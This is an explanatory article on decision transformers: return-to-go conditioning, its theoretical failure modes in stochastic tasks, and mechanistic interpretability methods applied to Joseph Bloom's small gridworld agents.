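# Mechanistic analysis of decision transformers and other sequence-model agents

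## Decision transformers and the tools used to look inside them

A decision transformer is an agent built like a language model. In most reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that act for reward, an agent learns by trying actions and adjusting towards those that bring reward. A decision transformer instead trains on recordings of other agents, learning to predict each action from what the agent had observed and how much reward it went on to receive. After training, an operator specifies a desired amount of reward, and the decision transformer takes the actions it predicts. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. It belongs to a wider family of sequence-model agents, whose actions come from a model trained to predict the next item in recorded episodes.

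Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic interpretability only if researchers examine the internals and support their claims by intervening on them and watching what changes. Most of this work concerns language models, but the same tools fit decision transformers because they are the same kind of network, with observations and actions in place of words.

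### Learning from recorded episodes

At each timestep $t$ an agent receives an observation $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. The $s$ stands for "state", which the decision transformer literature mostly uses interchangeably with "observation", even though in many tasks the agent sees only part of the true state. A trajectory is the ordered record of every observation, action and reward in one episode, up to the last step $T$.

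In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of trajectories, which any mixture of good and bad agents may have produced, and it cannot test what other actions would have led to. This causes trouble for the usual methods, which learn a value function, an estimate of future reward. They update each estimate towards the reward just received plus their own estimate for the next step, a procedure called bootstrapping. If an action never appears in the data, its estimate can be far too high, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will favour such overestimated actions. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the main rival method in the 2021 experiments, counters this by keeping its value estimates deliberately low, whereas the decision transformer doesn't learn a value function.

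### Return-to-go and the training loss

What it has is one extra number per timestep, the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

There is no discounting of later rewards. In a recording the whole future is already on file, so anyone preparing the data can compute this number for every step. Chen and colleagues then lay the trajectory out as a sequence in the order return, observation, action:

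$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T$$

The model's input is the last $K$ timesteps, with three tokens per timestep, for $3K$ tokens in total. A separate learned linear layer turns each kind of input into a vector (images go through a small convolutional network instead), and the model adds a learned vector for the timestep. All three tokens in a timestep share this vector, whereas in a language model every token has its own position. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

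The model predicts the action $a_t$ at the position of the observation token $s_t$. By then it has had access to the current return-to-go and the current observation, but not to the answer. For discrete actions the training loss is ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the timesteps in the window:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t}\right)$$

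For continuous actions, such as joint torques, training uses squared error instead. Chen and colleagues found that also training the model to predict observations or returns did not improve performance, so the standard version predicts only actions. In effect, the model learns which actions were common in recorded episodes that had a similar history and ended with the given return.

When the agent acts, its future rewards are not yet known, so the operator has to set the first return token by hand. After each action, the surrounding program, not the network, subtracts the reward just earned, $\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t$, and feeds the result back to the network. On Atari games, Chen and colleagues set the first value to either the highest return in the dataset or about five times that. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes starting above the theoretical maximum as general practice.

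### A four-step episode, twice

A gridworld is a small board of squares on which an agent turns, steps forward and picks things up. In this example, an episode lasts four steps and the total reward is 4. The rewards can be scattered, with 1 for a coin, 0 for a plain step, 2 for a gem and 1 for reaching the exit, or the agent can receive all 4 as a single final reward at the exit.

| Step | Scattered rewards: reward | Scattered rewards: return-to-go | Single final reward: reward | Single final reward: return-to-go |
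|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Under scattered rewards, if the agent now acts with a request for 4 but misses the gem, the token at step 4 is 3, compared with 1 in the recording. The token therefore reflects both what the operator asked for and how the episode has gone so far. With a single final reward, the token is 4 at every step whatever the agent does, because the only subtraction comes after the last action. The agent then has to get all its information about progress from the observations, past actions and timestep.

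That difference matters for interpretability because an analyst can change a constant token without altering the rest of the episode, whereas a token that counts down depends on the rewards the agent has already received. Most of the gridworld tasks in this literature give a reward only at the end, so the token stays constant until then.

The constant token does not seem to hurt performance much. Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the final timestep on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the decision transformer's score fell from 82.7 to 78.5 on one dataset, from 67.6 to 60.7 on a second, and hardly at all on a third. On the first dataset, the score of CQL, which needs frequent rewards to propagate its estimates, fell from 48.6 to 2.0.

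### What the 2021 experiments found

The decision transformer averaged 74.7 across nine combinations of simulated robot and dataset, compared with 63.9 for CQL, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On four Atari games, where 100 is a professional gamer's score, it roughly matched CQL on three and scored far lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). Scores are averaged over three training runs, which varied widely on Breakout.

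Key-to-Door, a gridworld, is closer to the tasks that interpretability researchers later chose. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and earns a reward at a door only if it took the key. Chen and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 episodes of random actions. The decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL. But a much cruder method, which copied only the successful episodes, reached 95.1%. So on this task, at least, the return token may do little more than pick out the successful episodes.

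The finding most relevant to interpretability is that changing the requested return changes the return the agent obtains. Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and plotted it against the obtained return, a plot now usually called a calibration curve. The two were highly correlated on every task they tested, and nearly equal on Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, a submarine game, they could prompt the agent with a higher return than that of the best episode in the dataset, which they read as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

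The Seaquest result deserves some suspicion. Their appendix gives the request used on that game as 1,450, about five times the dataset's maximum, which puts the maximum near 290. Yet a comparison model with no return input at all averaged 969 points. Either the two figures are on different scales, or beating the recordings on Seaquest did not require a return token. The correlations elsewhere are on firmer ground, but they too are facts about behaviour and leave open how the number acts inside the network. (It may not even need the whole series of past return tokens: Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest one affects the action.)

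The decision transformer design is still in use. *Decision Titan* (2026) builds on it in work on long-term memory, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a chapter to it and its variants.

### Two agents to compare it with

A decision transformer without the return token is a behaviour clone, a model that copies recorded actions with no return or skill input. It imitates the average behaviour in its data, and the operator cannot request better or worse performance.

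A toy example makes the difference plain. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a model card for a hobby-sized agent, describes a corridor with a nearby prize worth 0.4 and a treasure worth more, which the agent can reach only by walking away from the prize, fetching a key and opening a door. The decision transformer took the nearby prize in all 300 episodes with a request of 0.4 and the treasure in all 300 with a request of 1.0. The behaviour clone ended where the request pointed 33.3% and 66.7% of the time. Those rates add up to 100%, as they should for a policy that behaves identically under both requests. (The clone was also about thirty times smaller, but no amount of size would supply the missing input.)

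An actor-critic network differs more deeply from a decision transformer because it learns from reward and has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates future reward. During training, an action becomes more likely when the outcome is better than the critic estimated and less likely when it is worse. A decision transformer isn't trained this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the decision transformer's return token as a target for behaviour, not an estimate of value. An actor-critic network computes expected reward, so a researcher can look for that computation, whereas the user of a decision transformer supplies the return as an input.

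A decision transformer can also be trained to include a critic of sorts. Chen and colleagues trained a variant on Key-to-Door that predicted returns as well as actions, and its predicted chance of success changed as events in the episode unfolded. The standard model is not directly trained to make such predictions.

### Why look inside these agents

Joseph Bloom argued in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) that these agents are at once small transformers, reinforcement learning agents and simulators of agents of varying quality. They are small enough to analyze in detail, and one number in their input changes how well they pursue their task. An analyst can keep the board fixed, change that number, and look for what changes inside the model.

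### The residual stream and attention heads

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads move information between positions. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites what is there; each adds its output. After $L$ layers the stream is therefore a plain sum,

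$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, turned this into a way of reading transformers: the stream does no processing itself and serves as the channel through which all the layers communicate.

Bloom trained a one-layer agent on Dynamic Obstacles, a gridworld where the agent has to reach a green square without hitting a wall or one of several randomly moving balls. The agent's context window held a single timestep, and it predicted the action from the observation's position, while the requested return entered at a different position. Any effect of the requested return on the action must therefore pass through an attention head, because only attention heads move information between positions.

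An attention head's computation has two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head reads from. It computes a score for each pair of positions, $x_{\text{to}}^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_{\text{from}}$, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head writes, $W_O W_V\, x_{\text{from}}$, scaled by the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two circuits are separable, in that a head's output is a linear function of what it reads when the attention pattern is held fixed.

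In Bloom's agent, the QK circuit of one head favours the observation over the return token when something is on the square ahead. If that object is an obstacle, the same head's OV circuit lowers the score for moving forward. Explaining why the agent stops requires both circuits, so pictures of attention weights are not enough. Chen and colleagues showed that their return-predicting variant attended to the moments of picking up the key and reaching the door, but this reveals only where the heads read, not what they did with the information.

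### Attribution, ablation and patching

In its last step, the model computes a logit for each action from the final stream vector $h_L$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit for action $a$ is the dot product $w_a \cdot h_L$. Because $h_L$ is a sum of the components' outputs, the logit can be split into one contribution per component, a method called logit attribution.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Bloom therefore measured contributions along a preference direction, the direction in the residual stream that raises one action's logit relative to another's, such as $w_{\text{forward}} - w_{\text{right}}$. Suppose an agent faces a ball, and along this direction the observation's own vector contributes +1.5, a head −2.0 and the MLP −1.0. The total is −1.5, so the agent is about a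 fifth as likely to move forward as to turn right ($e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$), and the head contributes most to that preference.

The arithmetic is exact only if nothing rescales the residual stream before the output. Most transformers rescale it with layer normalisation, though for a given input analysts can treat this as approximately a scaling factor. Bloom removed layer normalisation from the model. A bigger limitation is that attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the output and misses what it causes later components to add.

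Ablation captures both. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the agent again. When Bloom ablated one of the two heads in the Dynamic Obstacles agent, with a requested return of 0.9, the agent walked into obstacles it had been avoiding. The ablation removed the head's own contribution against moving forward and also reduced the MLP's contribution in the same direction. Attribution to the head alone would have missed the change in the MLP. If the behaviour survives an ablation, the result is harder to interpret, because the component may be irrelevant or another part of the network may do the same job.

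Activation patching tests whether a particular activation carries a particular piece of information, which is narrower than what ablation tests. It needs two runs that differ in one respect. MemoryDT, the three-layer decision transformer in Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023), suits this method well. The agent sees an instruction object, either a key or a ball, and then has to go to the matching object at one of two locations. A researcher records the activations in a run where the instruction is a key, copies one of them into a run where it is a ball, and checks whether the agent heads for the key.

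The usual measure is the restored logit difference, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch reproduces:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{ball}}}{M_{\text{key}} - M_{\text{ball}}}$$

Here $M$ is the logit for turning towards the key minus the logit for turning towards the ball. If $M$ is +3 in the key run, −3 in the ball run and +1.5 after the patch, the patch has restored 4.5 of the 6-point gap, or 75%. Barez and colleagues warn that this fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the two runs hardly differ, so the percentage means little without the size of the original gap.

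### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Attribution, ablation and patching work with parts of the network defined by its architecture. But the information an analyst cares about (where the goal is, whether the agent holds the key) may not be confined to one head or neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, that learns to predict a property from recorded activations $h$. The analyst chooses the property in advance. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) gives a gridworld example, though not with a decision transformer. On a 9-by-7 board, a probe on one agent's activations could decode its partner's hidden intent. The same pipeline failed on Overcooked, a more complicated cooperative cooking game.

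A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the most common way to overread it is to conclude that the agent uses that information. In the episode with coins and gems, for example, the return-to-go under scattered rewards falls as the agent collects things, so a probe for "has the agent picked up the gem?" might succeed just by reading the return token. Barez and colleagues recommend training the probe on random labels as a control, to see how much of its accuracy comes from its own flexibility. To test whether the agent uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the agent acts differently.

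A sparse autoencoder needs no named property. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a few active features $z$ from a large learned set, then rebuilds $h$ from them. In its basic form it minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The left-hand term rewards faithful reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises having many features active at once. With a stream of 128 dimensions and eight features per dimension, the set would hold 1,024 features, most of them at zero on any given step.

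*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers trained on mazes. Researchers using this method hope to find features such as one that is active exactly when two neighbouring squares are connected. An analyst has to work out what each feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it. The method has known faults: features can duplicate one another, a specific feature can absorb cases that belong to a general one, and a different random seed can yield a different set of features. As with a probe, the analyst must intervene on a feature to find out whether the agent's action depends on it.

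## What a model trained on returns has to compute

With unlimited data and a large enough network, a decision transformer minimizes its training loss by giving each action a probability equal to its frequency among recorded episodes with the same history and return-to-go. Bayes' rule splits this frequency into a factor that depends on the return and one that does not.

### Habit and evidence

Let $s$ stand for everything the model has seen so far, including past observations and actions, and $R$ for the requested return-to-go. Then

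$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\; p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)}$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive this formula and describe it as a reweighting of the recorded behaviour. The first factor, $p(a \mid s)$, is how often the recorded agents took action $a$ in that situation, which is what a behaviour clone learns. The second, $p(R \mid s, a)$, is how often they earned $R$ after taking it. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities sum to one. For continuous returns, probability densities replace the frequencies, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows.

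The second factor describes the returns the recorded agents earned after taking $a$, including the effects of their later mistakes, rather than the best return available. A decision transformer has no critic, but its ideal output depends on the distribution of returns after each action, which a critic might estimate. It needs only the ratios between actions, though, and these may be easier to learn than the returns themselves.

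Comparing two actions makes the denominator cancel, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p(a_1 \mid s,R)}{p(a_2 \mid s,R)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p(a_1 \mid s)}{p(a_2 \mid s)}}_{\text{habit}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p(R \mid s,a_1)}{p(R \mid s,a_2)}}_{\text{evidence}}$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the two actions' logits, which is the quantity an analyst measures along a preference direction.

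Suppose every episode ends in a high or a low return. A high return follows the first action 80% of the time and the second action 20% of the time. If both actions are equally common in the data, the habit term is zero, and a request for a high return gives log-odds of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in favour of the first action. A request for a low return reverses the sign. The lower half of the table covers the case where the recorded agents rarely took the first action.

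| First action's share of the data | Requested return | Habit | Evidence | Sum | Probability of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | High | 0 | +1.39 | +1.39 | 80% |
| 50% | Low | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 10% | High | −2.20 | +1.39 | −0.81 | 31% |
| 10% | Low | −2.20 | −1.39 | −3.58 | 3% |

In the third row, the model fully conditions on the requested return but still assigns a higher probability to the worse action, because the better one was so rare in the training data.

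### What this predicts about the internals

If a trained network comes close to this ideal, some components should favour an action by the same amount whatever return the operator requests, and the contributions of others should vary with the request. In the one-layer agent that Joseph Bloom analysed, for example, the observation's own vector often favours moving forward before any attention head has read the return. The network also has to combine the return with the observation somewhere, because a return token that favoured the same action equally in every situation would be enough only in a task where that action is always good.

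These predictions are about the sum of the two terms, and a network can get the sum right without keeping the terms in separate components. Averaging the logits over high and low requests recovers the habit term only when the evidence cancels, as it does in the table because 80% and 20% are symmetrical. If a high return followed the second action 50% of the time, the evidence would be +0.47 for a high request and −0.92 for a low one, which average to −0.22. A behaviour clone trained on the same data gives a more direct estimate of habit.

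The ideal is also undefined for a return that never occurs in the data, because $p(R \mid s,a)$ and $p(R \mid s)$ are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The output then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. This applies to the common practice of requesting more than the recorded maximum. Trained networks can deviate from the ideal even for returns that do occur in the data. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) compared the returns that a multi-game model predicted with those in its training data and found a large mismatch, so the model's predictions did not satisfy Bayes' rule.

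### The return as evidence about the recorded agent

Recordings often come from several agents. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used two training runs for each of 41 Atari games, with 50 saved versions of the player from each run, ranging from beginner to expert. A high return in such data suggests that a good player produced the episode. If $k$ labels the recorded agent, the ideal output is a weighted mixture:

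$$p(a \mid s,R) = \sum_k p(k \mid s,R)\; p(a \mid s,R,k)$$

The return token therefore acts partly as a clue to which agent the model should imitate.

MemoryDT shows how this can work with only two agents. Bloom generated a third of its training episodes by sampling a trained agent's actions at temperature 1, and the rest at temperature 5, which makes the actions much more random. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time at temperature 1 and 20% of the time at temperature 5 (illustrative figures, not Bloom's). Before the model sees a return, the chance that it is imitating the temperature-1 agent is 33%. A request for success raises that chance to 70%, and a request for failure lowers it to 3%.

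In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom describes the return token as leaking imperfect information about the agent, since the noisy version sometimes succeeds too. At a requested return of 0, MemoryDT spread its probability over more actions, including "drop" and "done", which are useless in this task and received no probability at a requested return of 0.90. This makes sense if a low return is also evidence of the noisy agent, which took useless actions more often, but it is hard to explain if the return only specifies which outcome to bring about. Bloom made these observations while trying out the model by hand, so they are suggestive at best.

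The evidence term therefore reflects correlation. If the good agents in a dataset happen to circle the board clockwise, a request for a high return will favour clockwise moves, whether or not they help. A component that responds to the return may track either the consequences of an action or the style of the agents that took it. To tell these apart, an analyst can change the requested return in a situation where no available action affects the outcome. Any change in the action probabilities there would suggest that the model is tracking the style of the agents.

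Past actions are also evidence about the agent. When Bloom forced MemoryDT off its usual route, the model's predictions began to resemble those of the noisy agent, even though the requested return had not changed. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a general version of this problem, in which a hidden factor shaped the recordings and a sequence model trained on them wrongly treats its own actions as evidence about the task. In a decision transformer, the hidden factor could be the recorded agent's skill, so one clumsy move sampled by chance could make further clumsy moves more likely.

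### Asking for luck

Conditioning on a return picks out the actions agents took when they got that return, which can be a poor guide to what to do. Suppose agents choose between a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and a sure payment of 5, and that both choices are equally common in the data.

| Requested return | Ideal model's choice | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
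| 0 | Gamble | 1 |
| 5 | Sure payment | 5 |
| 10 | Gamble | 1 |

In the data, only gambling ever returned 10, so requesting a return of 10 makes the agent gamble every time. It then averages 1, when it could have averaged 5. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the model already predicts the recordings perfectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that requesting a high return favours actions with a high upper tail of returns over those with a high average.

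*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with three actions that are equally common in the training data. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. Among episodes that ended with exactly 1, two thirds had taken the safe action and one third a gamble with an average return of −2.5. A model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses actions in those proportions and averages $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$, although always taking the safe action would return exactly 1. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the paper's return-conditioned agent won about 60% of the time at best, and training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference.

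They also proved when a request is reliably achievable: learning that an episode met the request must reveal nothing extra about how the environment's random events turned out. Winning 10 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble came off. Their remedy, ESPER, groups recorded episodes so that the grouping contains no information about luck, then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. On 2048 this raised the best score from 0.57 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 for Conservative Q-Learning. (Their Connect Four result is harder to use, since they give the ordinary decision transformer's best score as 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in another.)

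Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, call a policy inconsistent when the return it obtains differs from the one requested. They object that ESPER can blend two quite different behaviours that have the same average return, and propose conditioning instead on a learned summary of the future, trained to exclude information about luck. An opponent's play can affect returns in the same way as luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high recorded return may only mean that the adversary was weak.

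Lee and colleagues sample the requested return from the model's predictions, which avoids implausible returns but not this problem. Their rule multiplies the predicted probability of each return by a factor that grows exponentially with the return. With their settings, the rule would select a return of 10 about 94% of the time in the gamble above.

### When conditioning finds a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave conditions under which an ideal return-conditioned model does obtain roughly what the operator requests:

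- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of recorded episodes earned exactly the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the chance that the environment departs from its usual response to an action is at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state itself may be random.
- **Consistent counting.** The request falls by each reward as the agent earns it, as it does in a standard decision transformer.

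For an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is then limited by

$$\text{requested} - \text{obtained} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the bound on the shortfall is too. If the requested return also equals the best possible return, the policy is optimal. But even when $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, the bound is 12, which is useless when the largest possible return is 10.

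A better-chosen request avoids the gamble, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found failures that no request can fix. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%. When the operator asks for success, the habit term (the log ratio of the actions' frequencies) is $-\ln 9$ and the evidence term (the log ratio of their success rates) is $+\ln 9$. The two terms cancel, so the model picks each action half the time.

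Even in a deterministic task, the recordings must include enough good episodes. In one task constructed to show this, good episodes are so rare that the number of recordings needed grows like $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For a 20-step episode, that is ten billion. A milder form of the problem appeared in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of negative reward. The recordings came from a random walk that usually lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return. These agents also can't, in general, combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another, as methods that learn values step by step can.

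Most standard benchmarks are deterministic or close to it, which helps explain why the 2021 calibration curves looked so good. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) added randomness, and the decision transformer's performance dropped notably. Conservative Q-Learning did best when randomness was high and the data was poor.

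Later theoretical papers disagree more about how to describe these failures than about the failures themselves. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed that imitating past outcomes may not improve on the recorded policy, though a simple change guarantees improvement under some assumptions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved a more favourable result for the narrower case where success is a yes-or-no outcome and is the real goal. In that case, imitating the actions from successful episodes never lowers the success rate, and when the method fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy. For example, with two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

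The gamble doesn't contradict this, because earning exactly 10 is a different goal from earning a high average return. Russo makes the two agree by labelling each episode a success with a probability proportional to its return. The gamble then succeeds 10% of the time and the sure payment 50%, so a model conditioned on success takes the sure payment five times in six and averages 4.33, up from 3 in the data. In some tasks, a high cut-off for success can improve on this by separating good actions more sharply, but past some point it starts to favour actions with volatile returns.

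Brun and Sun (2026) showed in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating Russo's kind of update converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy already took. A decision transformer trained once on fixed recordings gets at most one such step, so we have no reason to expect it to be optimal, even in the favourable case.

### Reading a low return

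An agent can use the return token and still earn far less than the operator requested. In the gamble, the token completely determines the choice at a request of 10, yet the agent averages a return of 1. Comparing requests of 0 and 10 would wrongly suggest that the agent ignores the token, since both lead to the same action. Strong habits, actions that hardly affect the outcome, and requests missing from the data can also make the return differ from the request.

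Even in a tiny agent, it can be hard to identify why the return it earns differs from the one requested. On Dynamic Obstacles, Bloom's agent earned a return closer to 0.8 when asked for about 0.3. Bloom first gave two explanations. The balls move randomly, which makes it hard to finish in a set number of steps, and few of the training recordings had low positive returns. A commenter replied that random delays could average out. Bloom agreed that they might with unlimited data, which leaves the shortage of recordings with low positive returns as the more likely explanation.

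A more direct test is to hold the history fixed, change the return token, and measure how far the logit differences move, over several requests and many situations. If nothing moves in one situation, the evidence term may simply be zero there. Russo's results suggest a second measurement, which compares the conditioned policy $\pi_+$ with the recorded policy $\pi_0$ in each state:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$$

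For exact conditioning on success, this quantity equals the relative gain in success rate from choosing the current action with $\pi_+$ and later actions with $\pi_0$. In the 80/20 example it is 0.36, matching the 36% rise in success rate from 0.5 to 0.68. An analyst could estimate it by comparing a decision transformer with a behaviour clone on recorded states, without running either agent. The equality holds only for an ideal model and a yes-or-no outcome. In a trained network, a large value therefore shows that the request changes the policy, but not that the change is an improvement.

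## Choosing a task, data and model that can be analysed

Much of what an analyst can find inside a decision transformer depends on choices made before training. In 2023, Joseph Bloom made these choices for the one-layer agent on Dynamic Obstacles, then changed most of them for the three-layer MemoryDT.

### Recordings that include failure

The training data needs both successes and failures, and they have to pass through the same situations. If every recorded episode earned the same return, the return token would be the same number throughout training, the evidence term from Bayes' rule would be zero for every pair of actions, and the model would learn only what a behaviour clone learns. An operator could still request a failure, but the response would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. If the recorded agents failed only in parts of the board that successful agents never visited,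 the outcome could be predicted from the observation alone, and the return would add no information.

A dataset of successes can still carry some information if the successes differ in speed. Both of Bloom's tasks come from Minigrid, a library of small gridworlds. Its documentation page for the first task, Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, gives the reward for reaching the goal as

$$r = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{steps allowed}}$$

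Hitting a ball ends the episode with a return of −1, running out of time gives 0, and reaching the goal gives between 0.1 and just under 1. A model trained only on successes could learn to reach the goal quickly or slowly, but it would have no examples of an agent hitting a ball or staying away from the goal.

For the first agent, Bloom got mixed data quickly by training another agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method, and saving the episodes it produced during training. The PPO agent failed often early in training and rarely later, so the data included both failures and successes. Bloom could not control the proportions, and returns near 0.8 far outnumbered those near 0.3. The PPO agent had also learned to succeed by going round the board clockwise, which Bloom thinks is probably why the decision transformer favours one turn over the other.

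For MemoryDT, described in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom trained a PPO agent to solve the task reliably, then recorded 24,000 of its episodes, a third at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. If one action's logit is 5 higher than another's, the agent chooses it about 148 times as often at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as often at temperature 5. The higher temperature therefore makes the agent stray from the best route, so the recordings include failures and also episodes where it recovers from its mistakes.

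This second dataset is easier to reason about because it contains two known policies, whereas a return of 0.8 in the first dataset could have come from any of the many versions that the PPO agent passed through. However, PPO training gave the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably, and the agent had learned to earn it by taking useless actions when they barely reduced its reward. At temperature 5, many of these actions ended up in the recordings.

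A simpler task needs fewer episodes. *Decision Transformer Pocket* used 4,000 corridor episodes of mixed quality, which was enough for its model to switch between two outcomes on request.

### A model small enough to read

Bloom trained versions of the first agent with 0, 1 or 2 layers, a residual stream of 32, 64 or 128 dimensions, 2 or 4 attention heads, and a context of 1, 3 or 9 timesteps. During training, Bloom tested how well each version performed when asked for a high return. The version that most reliably performed well had 1 layer, 128 dimensions, 2 heads and a context of 1 timestep.

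An agent needs at least one layer to respond to the requested return, because a model with no layers has no attention heads to bring in that information. Limiting the context to a single timestep simplifies the analysis further, because the heads can read only the return and the current observation. However, an agent with so little context can't remember earlier timesteps, so it isn't suitable for tasks that need memory, like MemoryDT's.

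As well as aiming for good performance, Bloom adjusted the training settings to make the model as interpretable as possible, and kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully. Bloom hoped that weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, would favour a general solution over a memorised one. Bloom saw some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable, so a decision transformer trained only to perform well might be harder to interpret than this one.

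Bloom removed layer normalisation from this agent, along with the tanh functions that the original design applies to its input vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the residual stream and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so a component that writes $c$ contributes roughly $w \cdot c/\sigma$ to a logit. Because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, removing one can also rescale the contributions of the others. In the earlier example of an agent facing a ball, the observation contributed +1.5 towards moving forward, a head −2.0 and the MLP −1.0. Without normalisation, removing the head's direct contribution leaves +0.5. With normalisation, if $\sigma$ also shrinks by a fifth, the remainder is $0.5/0.8 \approx 0.63$.

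Removing layer normalisation makes the agent less like ordinary transformers and can make training less stable. Bloom lists the lack of layer normalisation, along with the single layer, the tiny context and the three possible actions, among the reasons why success here is only weak evidence about more complicated decision transformers.

MemoryDT is somewhat less convenient to analyse. It has three layers of eight heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a context of 26 tokens, which covers nine timesteps without the final action that it has to predict. Bloom kept layer normalisation and the nonlinear activation function GeLU, but wished the model could do without them. Because the task gives a reward only at the end, the longer context contains nine identical copies of the return token, and a head could read any of them. Changing the requested return means changing every copy, which is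 partly why Bloom considered moving to models without a return token.

### How the observation reaches the network

A Minigrid agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. Minigrid encodes each square as three integers, which give the object's type, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*, the object type is 1 for an empty square, 2 for a wall and 6 for a ball, and Bloom gives 8 for the goal.

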